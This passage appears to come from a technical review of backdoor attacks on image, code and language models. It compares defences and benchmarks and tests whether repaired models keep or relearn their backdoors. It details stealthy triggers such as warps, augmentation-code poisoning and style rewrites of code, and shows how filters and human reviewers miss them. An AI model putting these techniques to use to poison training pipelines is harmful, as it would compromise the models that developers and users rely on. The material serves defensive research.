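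A change this small is hard for a network to learn, and Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training on the poisoned pictures converged with difficulty. They added adversarial examples, pictures altered just enough to push the model towards the target class, and trained the model not to treat those alterations as the trigger. The backdoor then worked 99.91% of the time on CIFAR-10. Augmentation code could easily reduce the number of colours, as some standard augmentation methods already do, but it would need a surrogate model to make the adversarial examples.

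### How far a WaNet result carries

In both papers the attacker trains the model and then delivers it to the victim. Nguyen and Tran don't consider defences that inspect the training data, because their victim never has the data. To test such a defence against WaNet, a benchmark has to save the warped pictures and give them to the defence. In those tests WaNet is in effect an attack through stored data, which is its main difference from *Flareon*.

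| | WaNet as benchmarked | Flareon |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion route | Attacker controls training, and data defences get the warped pictures as files | Augmentation code, with nothing saved |
| Labels | Changed to the target class on triggered pictures | All correct |
| Poisoning rate | Usually between 0.5% and 20% | 80% of every batch, chosen afresh each time |
| Targets | One class | Any class, each with its own warp |
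| Warp | Smooth, set by a few control points | A separate random displacement for each pixel, no further than its neighbours |

The rotation attack of Rance and colleagues resembles WaNet more closely in two of these respects, since it also changes labels and has a single target. But a 45° rotation changes an image far more than WaNet's warp does.

For a defence that operates on the finished model, a good result against WaNet is fair evidence that it can handle a faint trigger spread over the whole picture when there is one target class. It is much weaker evidence about Flareon, which has ten target classes and warps a large majority of the pictures. These differences could disrupt the defence in ways that a test against WaNet would not show.

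If a filter on stored data succeeds against WaNet, that is no evidence about augmentation attacks, because those leave only clean files for it to inspect. Failure is more informative, since a filter that misses warped pictures on disk is unlikely to do better when there are none to find. *FLARE* (2024), which proposes a filter of that name (unrelated to Flareon), compares six such methods on WaNet. With no defence, the backdoor worked 97.83% of the time. Activation Clustering, FLARE and two other methods each brought this below 1%, but SCALE-UP left it at 96.44% and MSPC at 94.34%. This result makes it less likely that SCALE-UP would detect Flareon's warps, which had been hard to predict. *FLARE* attributes the difficulty of WaNet to its correctly labelled warped pictures, which resemble the poisoned ones.

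Activation Clustering did much better here than on saved rotations, where it sometimes caught nothing. A possible reason, according to Abad and colleagues, is that WaNet is hard to see in the picture but not in the model's internal features, which Activation Clustering examines. A defence of this type may therefore score well on WaNet and still miss a trigger that is better hidden in those features.

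### Fifteen defences under the same conditions

Abad and colleagues took their 183 papers from nine leading AI and security conferences. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Their five attacks were BadNets, WaNet, Blended (a transparent overlay), AdvDoor (a faint adversarial pattern) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data and left every defence on its default settings. The 2,798 successful runs behind the main comparison took over 170 days of computing time.

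WaNet often failed to implant a backdoor even without a defence. Its average success rate was 34–48% on CIFAR-100 and 48–68% on ImageNet-1K, depending on the network, while BadNets averaged 97–99% on CIFAR-100 and 80–83% on ImageNet-1K. The low poisoning rates are probably part of the reason, because Xu, Xu and Zhu later found that WaNet mostly failed to install on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate. A defence that lowers the average success rate to 20% has therefore achieved less against WaNet than against BadNets.

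On MNIST, PDB and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) did best against WaNet, cutting attack success to roughly 10–18% while keeping clean accuracy between about 92% and 99%. I-BAU could reduce attack success further, but it also lowered clean accuracy. Chance alone doesn't explain the remaining 10–18%, even with ten classes, because Narcissus, which failed on MNIST, scored under 0.2% in the same tests. As with the filters tested on saved rotations, the average could include a few models in which the backdoor survived almost intact.

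PDB and NAD also gave the best balance on CIFAR-100, averaged over all the attacks and networks. The ranges below are percentages across the four poisoning rates. Trap and Replace is a training-stage defence that traps the backdoor in part of the network, which the defender later replaces.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 attack success | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K attack success | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy |
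|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 21–37 | 61–65 | Failed or timed out | Failed or timed out |
| NAD | 21–33 | 62–65 | 43–50 | 0.1 |
| Trap and Replace | 18–27 | 48–55 | 2–12 | 12–15 |
| CBD (two networks) | 13–46 | 41–60 | 1–59 | 30–33 |
| I-BAU | 25–26 | 38–40 | 0–4 | 1–2 |
| Meta-Sift | 8–68 | 9–13 | 0–1 | 71 |
| Spectral Signatures | 41–95 | 47–58 | 84–98 | 14–16 |
| SCALE-UP | 49–84 | 56–63 | 79–100 | 17–20 |
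| BadExpert | 67–99 | 80–82 | 57–69 | 77 |

Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, the hardest dataset. Against WaNet it kept clean accuracy at about 71% and attack success at 0.7% or less, and it did equally well against BadNets and Blended. But Meta-Sift inspects stored files, so this result doesn't apply to augmentation attacks, which leave those files clean.

BadExpert also preserved clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, but it failed to stop most of the attacks. Abad and colleagues name WaNet as the exception. This fits the expectation that BadExpert might handle a transformation trigger, although WaNet was already weak on this dataset.

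NAD's ImageNet-1K models were useless. Their clean accuracy was 0.1%, which a model can reach on 1,000 classes by giving the same answer for every image. An average attack success near 50% could come from some models always answering with the target class and others never doing so. NAD got exactly 50% even when Abad and colleagues had poisoned nothing.

NAD and I-BAU might still work on large datasets despite these collapses. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. Meta-Sift's results support this, since it ruined models on CIFAR-100 but not on the much harder ImageNet-1K. A defender with a new dataset would face the same problem, though, because the papers seldom explain how to choose the settings.

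Single runs were also unreliable. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence, clean accuracy was mostly stable, but attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

### What defence papers usually test

The survey helps explain why the results changed so much between datasets. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Most papers used three datasets and between one and five attacks. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and the five most popular all dated from 2021 or earlier. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how well the attacks were hidden, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Abad and colleagues found that three defences, including PDB, did not finish within ten hours in some of their tests.

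About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Elsewhere, Abad and colleagues write that researchers almost never test defences against such attackers, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure. That figure may include papers that only discuss an adaptive attacker or test a weak one. Either way, researchers have never tested many of the defences against a trigger designed to evade them, which someone writing malicious augmentation code could create.

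Abad and colleagues also ran each defence on unpoisoned models. Without a defence, these models averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100. PDB reduced this to 72%, NAD to 68% and I-BAU to 40%. Much of the accuracy loss that appears to come from removing a backdoor may therefore occur even without one.

### A learning rate that never falls

BackdoorBench measures how much a defence reduces a backdoored model's clean accuracy by comparing it before and after the defence. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026; not the Xu and colleagues behind BATT) found that for three attacks, including WaNet and BPP, the result depends heavily on how the benchmark originally trained the model.

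The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training normally starts with large steps and finishes with small ones, which let the model settle and usually add some accuracy. BackdoorBench trains most of its backdoored models for 100 epochs with a learning rate that falls smoothly. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware (which makes a different trigger for each picture), the learning rate stays at 0.01 throughout because the first scheduled reduction comes at epoch 100, just as training ends.

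The learning-rate schedule came from the attacks' own code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, long enough for the reductions to take effect. BackdoorBench shortened the training but kept the reductions at their original epochs, and its 2022 paper lists these settings. On its public leaderboard, the three attacks produced the least accurate models in 30 of 31 CIFAR comparisons at poisoning rates up to 5%.

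Fine-tuning an undertrained model gives it some of the training it missed. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and NAD bring most models to roughly the same accuracy, almost regardless of where they started. If that level is 93%, a model that starts at 94% loses a point and one that starts at 90% gains three. For the second model, the leaderboard shows a defence that removes the backdoor and improves accuracy. Anyone who receives a poorly trained model would benefit from that improvement, but it has little to do with removing a backdoor.

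To confirm the cause, Xu, Xu and Zhu swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. They trained 11 models of each kind with almost no poisoned data and applied fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD. The last column shows the average drop in clean accuracy across the three defences, in percentage points, so a negative number means accuracy rose.

| Training recipe | Learning rate | Accuracy before the defence (%) | Loss from the defence |
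|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (as supplied) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls smoothly | 94.18 | +0.78 |
| BadNets | Falls smoothly (as supplied) | 93.71 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09 | −2.08 |

The sign followed the schedule, not the attack, in all 44 models. The same reversal appeared for BPP, for fine-tuning on a second network, and for WaNet in another toolkit after Xu, Xu and Zhu shortened its training in the same way. But the explanation has limits, because their prediction that defended models would return to a common level failed in several other settings, including Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-100.

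### Subtracting the never-poisoned twin

Xu, Xu and Zhu call the nearly unpoisoned models in that experiment "never-poisoned twins". Each twin has the same recipe, schedule and random seed as the backdoored model and goes through the same defence. BackdoorBench does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so they usually poisoned ten pictures out of 50,000 and accepted the twin only if the trigger worked less than 5% of the time. Using no poisoned pictures changed the results by at most 0.35 points. They call the twin's loss the "tare", after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted when weighing goods.

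Fine-tuning a BadNets model gives these four accuracies, worked out from the average differences they report:

| | Before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 91.65 | 90.64 | 1.01 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71 | 93.58 | 0.13 |
| Twin's lead | 2.06 | 2.94 | |

A leaderboard would show a loss of 1.01 points for the poisoned model. The twin had no backdoor to remove and still lost 0.13 points, which leaves 1.01 − 0.13 = 0.88 points that depend on the poisoning. The twin also started 2.06 points ahead, so comparing the two models after the defence gives a larger difference of 93.58 − 90.64 = 2.94 points. It is not possible to tell from the data how much of either difference comes from removing the backdoor, so Xu, Xu and Zhu report the twin's loss beside the usual figure and do not correct the leaderboard.

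They repeated the calculation for eight defences on BadNets, with 11 pairs of models. The figures are percentage points, averaged over the runs in which the defence removed the backdoor. SAU is another repair method based on unlearning.

| Defence | Reported cost | Twin's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
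| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

The twin lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points under seven of the eight defences. Under SAU and I-BAU, it lost more than the backdoored model did, so the losses reported for these two defences don't measure what it takes to remove a backdoor. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In a separate test, Fine-Pruning led to a loss of 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

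ABL destroyed the twin, as it did 41 of the 50 twins that Xu, Xu and Zhu trained for seven attacks. With no poison to isolate, ABL presumably unlearns correct answers. It might do the same in an augmentation attack if it recorded only file numbers. In Abad and colleagues' unpoisoned CIFAR-100 runs, however, models trained with ABL averaged about 80% accuracy, the same as undefended ones. The damage may therefore depend on the dataset or on BackdoorBench's version of ABL.

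Neural Cleanse, which repairs a model only if it first detects a backdoor, also falsely detected one in 16 of the same 50 twins. For BadNets, it did so in five of 11. A defender who relied on it would often have repaired a model that had no backdoor.

### How much the audit changes

BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate leaves out the apparent gains in accuracy, because the formula counts any gain as a loss of zero. If a defence cuts attack success by 95 points and raises clean accuracy by three, the score is (0.95 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.975, the same as if accuracy had not changed. On the public leaderboard, this rule took effect in 13 of 15 cases for the three undertrained attacks and in none of the 25 cases for five well-trained ones. The rule keeps the false gain out of the score, but it also makes a defence look harmless to accuracy when it might have lowered the accuracy of a well-trained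 model.

Xu, Xu and Zhu reviewed 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench. Two of them, which propose TSBD and CGD, claim to improve clean accuracy, and those claims depend on the undertrained models. The CGD paper reports a gain of 3.4% on WaNet. When Xu, Xu and Zhu ran CGD on a never-poisoned twin, clean accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the supplied schedule and dropped by 0.41 points with a falling learning rate. PDB's small average gain on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, also comes from WaNet and BPP, although Xu, Xu and Zhu did not rerun PDB to test the cause. One person read all the papers, so another reader might judge some differently.

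A backdoored model's low starting accuracy does not change how defences rank against a single attack, because they all start from the same model and their measured accuracy losses shift by the same amount. Retraining the WaNet models with a falling learning rate reversed the order of three of the 28 pairs of defences, but none of the three differences was reliable across seeds. Low starting accuracy can still distort comparisons between attacks, averages over several attacks and claims that a defence beats the undefended model.

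The audit also doesn't change the attack success column, so a defence that failed to remove a backdoor on the leaderboard still failed. But the learning rate can affect removal too. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD removed BadNets in 33 of 33 tests when the learning rate had fallen normally, and in 15 of 33 when it had not. A backdoor counted as removed if the trigger worked no more than 5% of the time. A benchmark that trains its models badly can therefore make a repair method look worse as well as better.

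On WaNet, the same three repairs succeeded in 21 of 24 tests with the supplied schedule and in all 33 with the corrected one. Rotation triggers were far harder to remove in the BATT experiments, where fine-tuning and NAD both failed. The two sets of tests used different datasets, poisoning rates and lengths of fine-tuning, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap. Even so, WaNet is a fairly easy test, and success on it is weak evidence that a repair method would remove a rotation backdoor.

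## Whether a repaired model still holds the backdoor

The repair results so far measure how often the attacker's own trigger still works. If the rate falls to 2%, the model may have lost the backdoor, or it may only have stopped responding to that trigger. Researchers have tried to tell which by searching for other inputs that set off the backdoor, measuring how quickly the model relearns it, and comparing the model's internal activity before and after the repair.

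### The backdoor direction

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, started from a picture's features, the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. (Abad also led the review of 183 defence papers.) They averaged the features of pictures that a backdoored model classified correctly, then did the same for copies of those pictures with the trigger added. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the backdoor direction:

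d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

With only two features, if clean pictures average (1, 2) and triggered ones average (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8).

As a check, they took a BadNets model's features for 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and shifted them along d, without changing the pictures. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% of the way to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

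They then searched each picture separately for small pixel changes that push the prediction towards the target class and also move the features along d. They call a successful change an alternative trigger. The tests covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two networks and four attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Input-Aware. Before any defence, the search succeeded on 63–100% of pictures, and on at least 92% of those from CIFAR-10.

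The next step was to repair the models and search again. The results for Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and BAN cover only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92 | 63.38 | 11.73 | 80.88 |
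| Blend | 7.86 | 79.11 | 9.44 | 87.48 |
| WaNet | 10.37 | 68.06 | 8.58 | 81.96 |
| Input-Aware | 10.43 | 85.02 | 21.13 | 74.22 |

The paper's introduction reports that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time once the original trigger's success rate has fallen to chance. None of these eight results is that high, so 63–87% is the better summary for NAD and BAN.

The third defence was fine-tuning on pictures that carried the original trigger but had correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to close to chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but plots show that alternative triggers still worked well. A related experiment instead fine-tuned the models on correctly labelled pictures with alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, triggers found by a new search then worked at least 95% of the time for BadNets, Blend and WaNet.

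### Would the same search fool a clean model?

Adversarial examples fool clean classifiers too. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a search for changes that fool the model has many combinations to try. Success on a repaired model is therefore evidence of a leftover backdoor only if the same search does clearly worse on a clean model.

Abad, Franch and colleagues did not run that control. They tried the original triggers on clean models and got chance-level results, which confirms that the triggers don't affect a clean model but doesn't show how the search would do on one. On backdoored CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored d did as well as theirs under the same limit on pixel changes (94–100% against 92–100%).

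They also measured alignment, meaning how far the altered pictures' features moved along d. Their search produced higher alignment than the ordinary search in every setting, but it was designed to reward alignment. Both searches ran only on backdoored models, so this measurement also lacks a baseline from a clean model.

Alignment would be hard to interpret even with a baseline. The features feed straight into the final layer, where d mainly raises the score of the target class. Any change that makes the model predict class 0 must raise that score relative to the others, so it will tend to move the features along d whether or not it uses the backdoor. A more informative test would compare d with the direction from other pictures towards genuine pictures of class 0.

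A theoretical argument in the same paper has a similar weakness, because it relies on compression that a clean network also performs. The argument is that the network compresses each picture from 3,072 numbers to 512, so many different pictures must end up with similar features, and some of them should activate the backdoor.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ran a similar search. They looked for one small change that, added to the original trigger, makes it work again on a repaired model. They also ran the missing control by repeating the search on clean models. In one version the searcher could see the model's weights, and in the other could only submit pictures and read the scores. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the rates for repaired models are averages over seven attacks and six defences.

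| Network and dataset | Clean, weights visible | Repaired, weights visible | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |

Repaired models were easier to fool in every row, so the repairs probably didn't remove the backdoor completely. But with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the gap is only nine points, and it shrinks to about seven after excluding the ten of the 42 repaired models on which the original trigger still worked more than 10% of the time. The 31-point gap on Tiny-ImageNet is much stronger evidence.

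Abad, Franch and colleagues tested NAD and BAN with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the setting in which a clean model is easiest to fool. Their success rates of 63–87% are mostly below the 85% that Zhu, Liang and Wu measured on clean models. They also searched for a separate change for each picture, which should be easier than finding one change that works on all of them, so the clean baseline for their search could be even higher than 85%. Their results therefore don't establish that the alternative triggers use the backdoor.

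An older study, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020), separated poisoned from clean models more clearly. Participants inspected adversarial examples for suspicious regions and turned those regions into small patches. The patches worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. A crude patch can alter an image in far fewer ways than a calculated change to every pixel, so it seldom fools a clean model. This is good evidence that a backdoor can respond to patterns other than its own trigger. However, the classifiers had not been repaired, and Sun and colleagues note that the method can't be applied directly to warps or filters.

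Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked inside the repaired models. They picked out the neurons most affected by the trigger and measured how similarly two models respond there to triggered pictures, with S = 1 for identical responses. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over the network's layers of

(S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)) / (1 − S(clean, backdoored))

The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the unrepaired model. If the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.8 and the clean model's is 0.3, the coefficient is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. It stayed high after repairs that had cut attack success almost to zero, and backdoors were usually easier to reactivate in models with higher coefficients. However, even a perfect repair might score above 0, because a repaired model, unlike the clean one, starts from the backdoored model's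 weights and may inherit some of the similarity.

### How quickly the backdoor comes back

To measure relearning, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, trained repaired CIFAR-10 models for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures, one to ten of them poisoned, depending on the attack. They used so few poisoned pictures because ten BadNets pictures were enough to raise a clean model's attack success rate significantly. The test therefore measures whether a repaired model learns the backdoor faster than a model that never had it.

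Min and colleagues included two controls, a clean model and an "exact" repair, which fine-tunes the model on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. The table shows the range of attack success across four attacks, in per cent. FT-SAM and FST are fine-tuning methods, and PAM is their own repair method.

| Model | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6–0.9 | 0.2–8.1 |
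| Exact repair | 0.5–3.4 | 0.4–4.9 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | 0.3–4.2 | 55–100 |
| I-BAU | 1.6–5.8 | 94–100 |
| FT-SAM | 2.0–4.8 | 72–100 |
| FST | 0.4–0.8 | 86–100 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.0–2.6 | 69–100 |
| PAM | 1.1–4.9 | 2.7–8.3 |

After five repairs that looked successful, the model could still relearn the backdoor from a few pictures. This is much stronger evidence than the search results, because the clean model barely responds.

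To explain the difference, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one. For most repairs, the trigger worked more than 20% of the time once the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend. With the exact repair, the trigger's success rate stayed near zero until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. Ordinary repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, when the model's weights are still close to the backdoored ones. PAM is designed to push the model further away by calculating its updates at a point partway back towards the backdoored model.

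They also built a probe that leaves the repaired model's weights alone and adds a small calculated change to each triggered picture. The first version also worked on clean models, as expected under the adversarial-example objection. They then added a penalty for changes that worked on the exactly repaired model, which they used as a substitute for a clean one. With the penalty, the probe raised attack success on repaired models by 66 points on average and rarely worked on genuinely clean models. Of the probes that alter pictures, this one is the best answer to the objection.

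The exact repair is also nearly the same procedure as the trigger-based fine-tuning of Abad, Franch and colleagues. According to the relearning test, the exact repair removes the backdoor, yet their search still found alternative triggers after fine-tuning. The relearning test could be missing something, but since their search had no clean control, it seems more likely that many of those triggers were ordinary adversarial examples.

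None of Min and colleagues' four attacks used a transformation trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relearning test with ten attacks, including WaNet. It also proposed a repair called BI-BAU, which trains the model on pictures altered to resemble the backdoor's features while keeping their original content. The WaNet results, given in per cent, depended heavily on the repair.

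| Repair | WaNet success after repair | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 8.0 | 97.7 |
| SAU | 1.8 | 96.1 |
| RNP (another pruning method) | 3.1 | 20.7 |
| PAM | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| ANP | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the real trigger | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A warping backdoor sometimes comes back after repair. Across all ten attacks, the attack success rate after relearning averaged 12% with BI-BAU, which lowered clean accuracy by about six points. PAM averaged 45%, far worse than in Min and colleagues' tests. Even fine-tuning on the real trigger failed once, when the success rate for a trigger made of faint reflections climbed back to 71%.

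The two groups also disagree about ANP on BadNets. Both used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, but after relearning, Min and colleagues measured 100% and Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured 3.6%. Relearning rates evidently depend on the details of training, repair and retraining, so a single figure is hard to interpret without a clean model put through the same steps for comparison.

Repaired language models can also relearn a backdoor from a few poisoned examples. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a repaired adapter, a small set of weights added to a language model, whose backdoor went from 0% to 100% success after one epoch of training on five poisoned examples. The base model and a harmlessly trained adapter both stayed at 0% after the same training. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), backdoors in models repaired with existing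 methods regained high success rates from as few as 50 poisoned examples. Removing the directions in the weights associated with the backdoor slowed this recovery considerably.

### One trigger in training, many in use

An attacker may also plan from the start to use triggers that never appeared in training. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) poisons stored data with a single trigger, then tests the model with variants of it. Each variant is the training trigger plus a limited offset, chosen using a separate surrogate model so that the variant's features stay close to those of the training trigger.

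With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the training trigger worked 99.5% of the time and the unseen variants 97.1%. Across five datasets, five networks and three poisoning rates, the variants worked at least 90% of the time on average. A defender who blocked only the exact training trigger would still be exposed to the variants.

Random offsets within the permitted directions worked 75% of the time, and 93.5% after Feng and colleagues kept only those with suitable features. Offsets outside those directions worked 10.1% of the time, which is chance level. The model therefore responds only to certain disturbances, and producing features similar to the trigger's matters more than looking like it. Running the successful variants on an unpoisoned model would show how much of their effect depends on the backdoor.

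Defences that reshape the model's features, including FST, suppressed the family of triggers more than defences that clean incoming pictures, though they often lowered clean accuracy more. But in Min and colleagues' tests, FST models relearned their backdoors, with attack success rates of at least 86%. A repair can apparently block many triggers at once and still leave the backdoor easy to restore.

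### Trying nearby angles and warps

For a rotation trigger, the natural alternative triggers to test are other angles. Randomly rotating the training pictures has been found to move the vulnerable angles instead of removing them, so testing a repaired model only at the attacker's angle could easily miss a surviving backdoor. Testing every 5° requires 72 angles and largely avoids the adversarial-example problem, because it varies one number instead of thousands of pixel values.

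The test still needs a control, because clean models also misclassify tilted pictures. Suppose a repaired model assigns 3% of pictures to the target class at the original 45° and 60% at 70°, while a matching model that was never poisoned assigns 8% at 70°. The 52-point difference at 70° would be strong evidence that a backdoor remains. If the tester reports only the repaired model's worst result across the 72 angles, the fair comparison is with the clean model's worst result.

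Finding no backdoor response at nearby angles would be weaker evidence that the backdoor has gone. WaNet and BATT both train the model to ignore variations on the trigger, so neighbouring warps or angles may not activate the backdoor even when it is intact. A relearning test, again compared with the twin, is a sensible second check.

The backdoor direction is harder to use here than with a patch. Rotating a picture by 45° changes its features considerably even in a clean model, so d would mix the ordinary effect of rotation with that of the backdoor. A tester could calculate the same direction in the twin and see whether moving along it also favours the target class. For Flareon, the tester would need ten directions, one for each class's warp, because averaging them could hide all ten.

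None of these studies planted a backdoor through augmentation code. The probes work on finished models, so how the backdoor was inserted should make little difference to the measurements. However, Flareon's very high poisoning rate might leave a backdoor that is harder to remove.

The attack route affects how much a leftover backdoor matters. If the malicious routine is still in the loader, the attacker hardly needs a leftover backdoor, because the routine can poison far more than the ten pictures that were enough to start teaching a clean model the backdoor in Min and colleagues' tests. A leftover backdoor is more useful to an attacker whose routine acts rarely to avoid notice. It is also a risk after the defender removes the routine, if someone later fine-tunes the model on data containing a few poisoned pictures.

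## Evidence from code and language models

Developers of code and language models also enlarge their training data automatically. A program can rewrite code in a different style, and a language model can paraphrase existing text or write new examples. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with a browser or other tools) can record its work for another model to learn from. An attacker who controls one of these steps can plant a backdoor without changing the original dataset, as an attacker who controls image augmentation can.

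Attacks on text pipelines are only partly comparable to image augmentation attacks. Text pipelines usually generate new examples once and save them, so the defender has a stored copy of the poisoned data, unlike in an image augmentation attack. A filter that fails on this stored text has failed under easier conditions than it would face against an image augmentation attack.

### Rewritten code as a trigger

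The nearest equivalent in code to rotating or warping an image is a rewrite that changes how a program looks but not what it does, such as replacing `i++` with `i = i + 1`. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, list 25 such patterns of nine types, including naming styles, the placement of variable declarations, and the form of loops. Their attacker rewrites some training examples in a rare style and changes their target outputs. This attack poisons the stored data, but a routine that rewrites code as it loads could use the same triggers.

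Ye and colleagues chose patterns that occur in fewer than 10% of programs in a large public collection. They also measured how quickly a model learns each trigger, using the average loss L on triggered examples after the first epoch and after epoch k:

sensitivity = (L₁ − Lₖ)/L₁

If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.1, the sensitivity is 0.95. Across 15 triggers, sensitivity correlated strongly with attack success (0.84 for one task and 0.79 for another). The most successful triggers are therefore the ones that models learn fastest. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) uses this fast learning to isolate poisoned images, but Ye and colleagues did not test a defence of that kind.

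The table gives attack success in per cent on CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters. The last column covers three attacks that either alter variable names in the code or insert "dead code" that never runs.

| Task | Rewrite, 1% poisoned | Rewrite, 5% | Rewrite, 10% | Inserted triggers, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate code | 93.72 | 98.86 | 99.45 | 99.65–100 |
| Spotting defects | 70.46 | 93.17 | 95.50 | 88.41–99.78 |
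| Translating Java to C# | 78.31 | 96.24 | 97.17 | 70.66–97.05 |
| Repairing bugs | 97.65 | 99.68 | 98.68 | 88.18–100 |

Rewrites also worked at least 92% of the time on two larger models, CodeT5 and StarCoder, with 10% of the data poisoned. Performance on clean code barely changed. The defect results need to be compared with a baseline, though, because the clean model classified only 63.61% of functions correctly. The weakest triggers in that task succeeded 25–30% of the time, which may be little more than the rate at which the model misses defects anyway.

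Ye and colleagues then ran four detectors on the poisoned data. Like the two older filters, the newer BadActs and DAN look for unusual internal activity. As before, "caught" and "lost" are the percentages of poisoned and clean examples flagged.

| Detector | Model | Inserted triggers caught | Rewrites caught / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | CodeT5 | 40–99 | 16.07 / 23.20 |
| Activation Clustering | StarCoder | 77–100 | 48.40 / 26.47 |
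| Spectral Signatures | CodeT5 | 44–82 | 19.47 / 4.10 |
| Spectral Signatures | StarCoder | 23–44 | 30.27 / 3.26 |
| BadActs | CodeT5 | 34–67 | 16.93 / 3.94 |
| BadActs | StarCoder | 45–62 | 2.40 / 4.68 |
| DAN | CodeT5 | 58–73 | 21.07 / 3.73 |
| DAN | StarCoder | 45–62 | 3.47 / 4.63 |

In three of the eight rows, the detector flagged a larger share of clean code than of rewritten code, so it did worse than picking examples at random. Only Spectral Signatures on StarCoder caught more rewrites than dead code. Overall, these results agree with the tests on saved rotations, in which filters became unreliable once the trigger changed the whole picture.

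People found rewrites hard to spot too. Two groups of ten participants with computer science backgrounds caught 92% and 100% of the dead-code examples by majority vote, but only 42% and 50% of the rewrites.

Poisoned examples give filters even less to detect when they contain no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) replaced secure code with vulnerable code that does the same job and left the task descriptions unchanged. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering failed to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones on three models. A tool that scans code for known vulnerabilities missed some poisoned examples and flagged some safe code. This attack is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor in the usual sense, but it resembles the AugMix attack, whose training images also contain no trigger.

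### Putting all code in one style

The obvious mitigation is to convert all training code to one style. Ye and colleagues tried it on the defect task against a trigger that rearranges the parts of a `for` loop. With 5% of the data poisoned, the results were:

| Style imposed on all training code | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.09 | 62.06 |
| A different layout for `for` loops | 7.15 | 63.45 |
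| `while` loops | 88.95 | 62.01 |
| The trigger's own layout | 99.23 | 61.75 |

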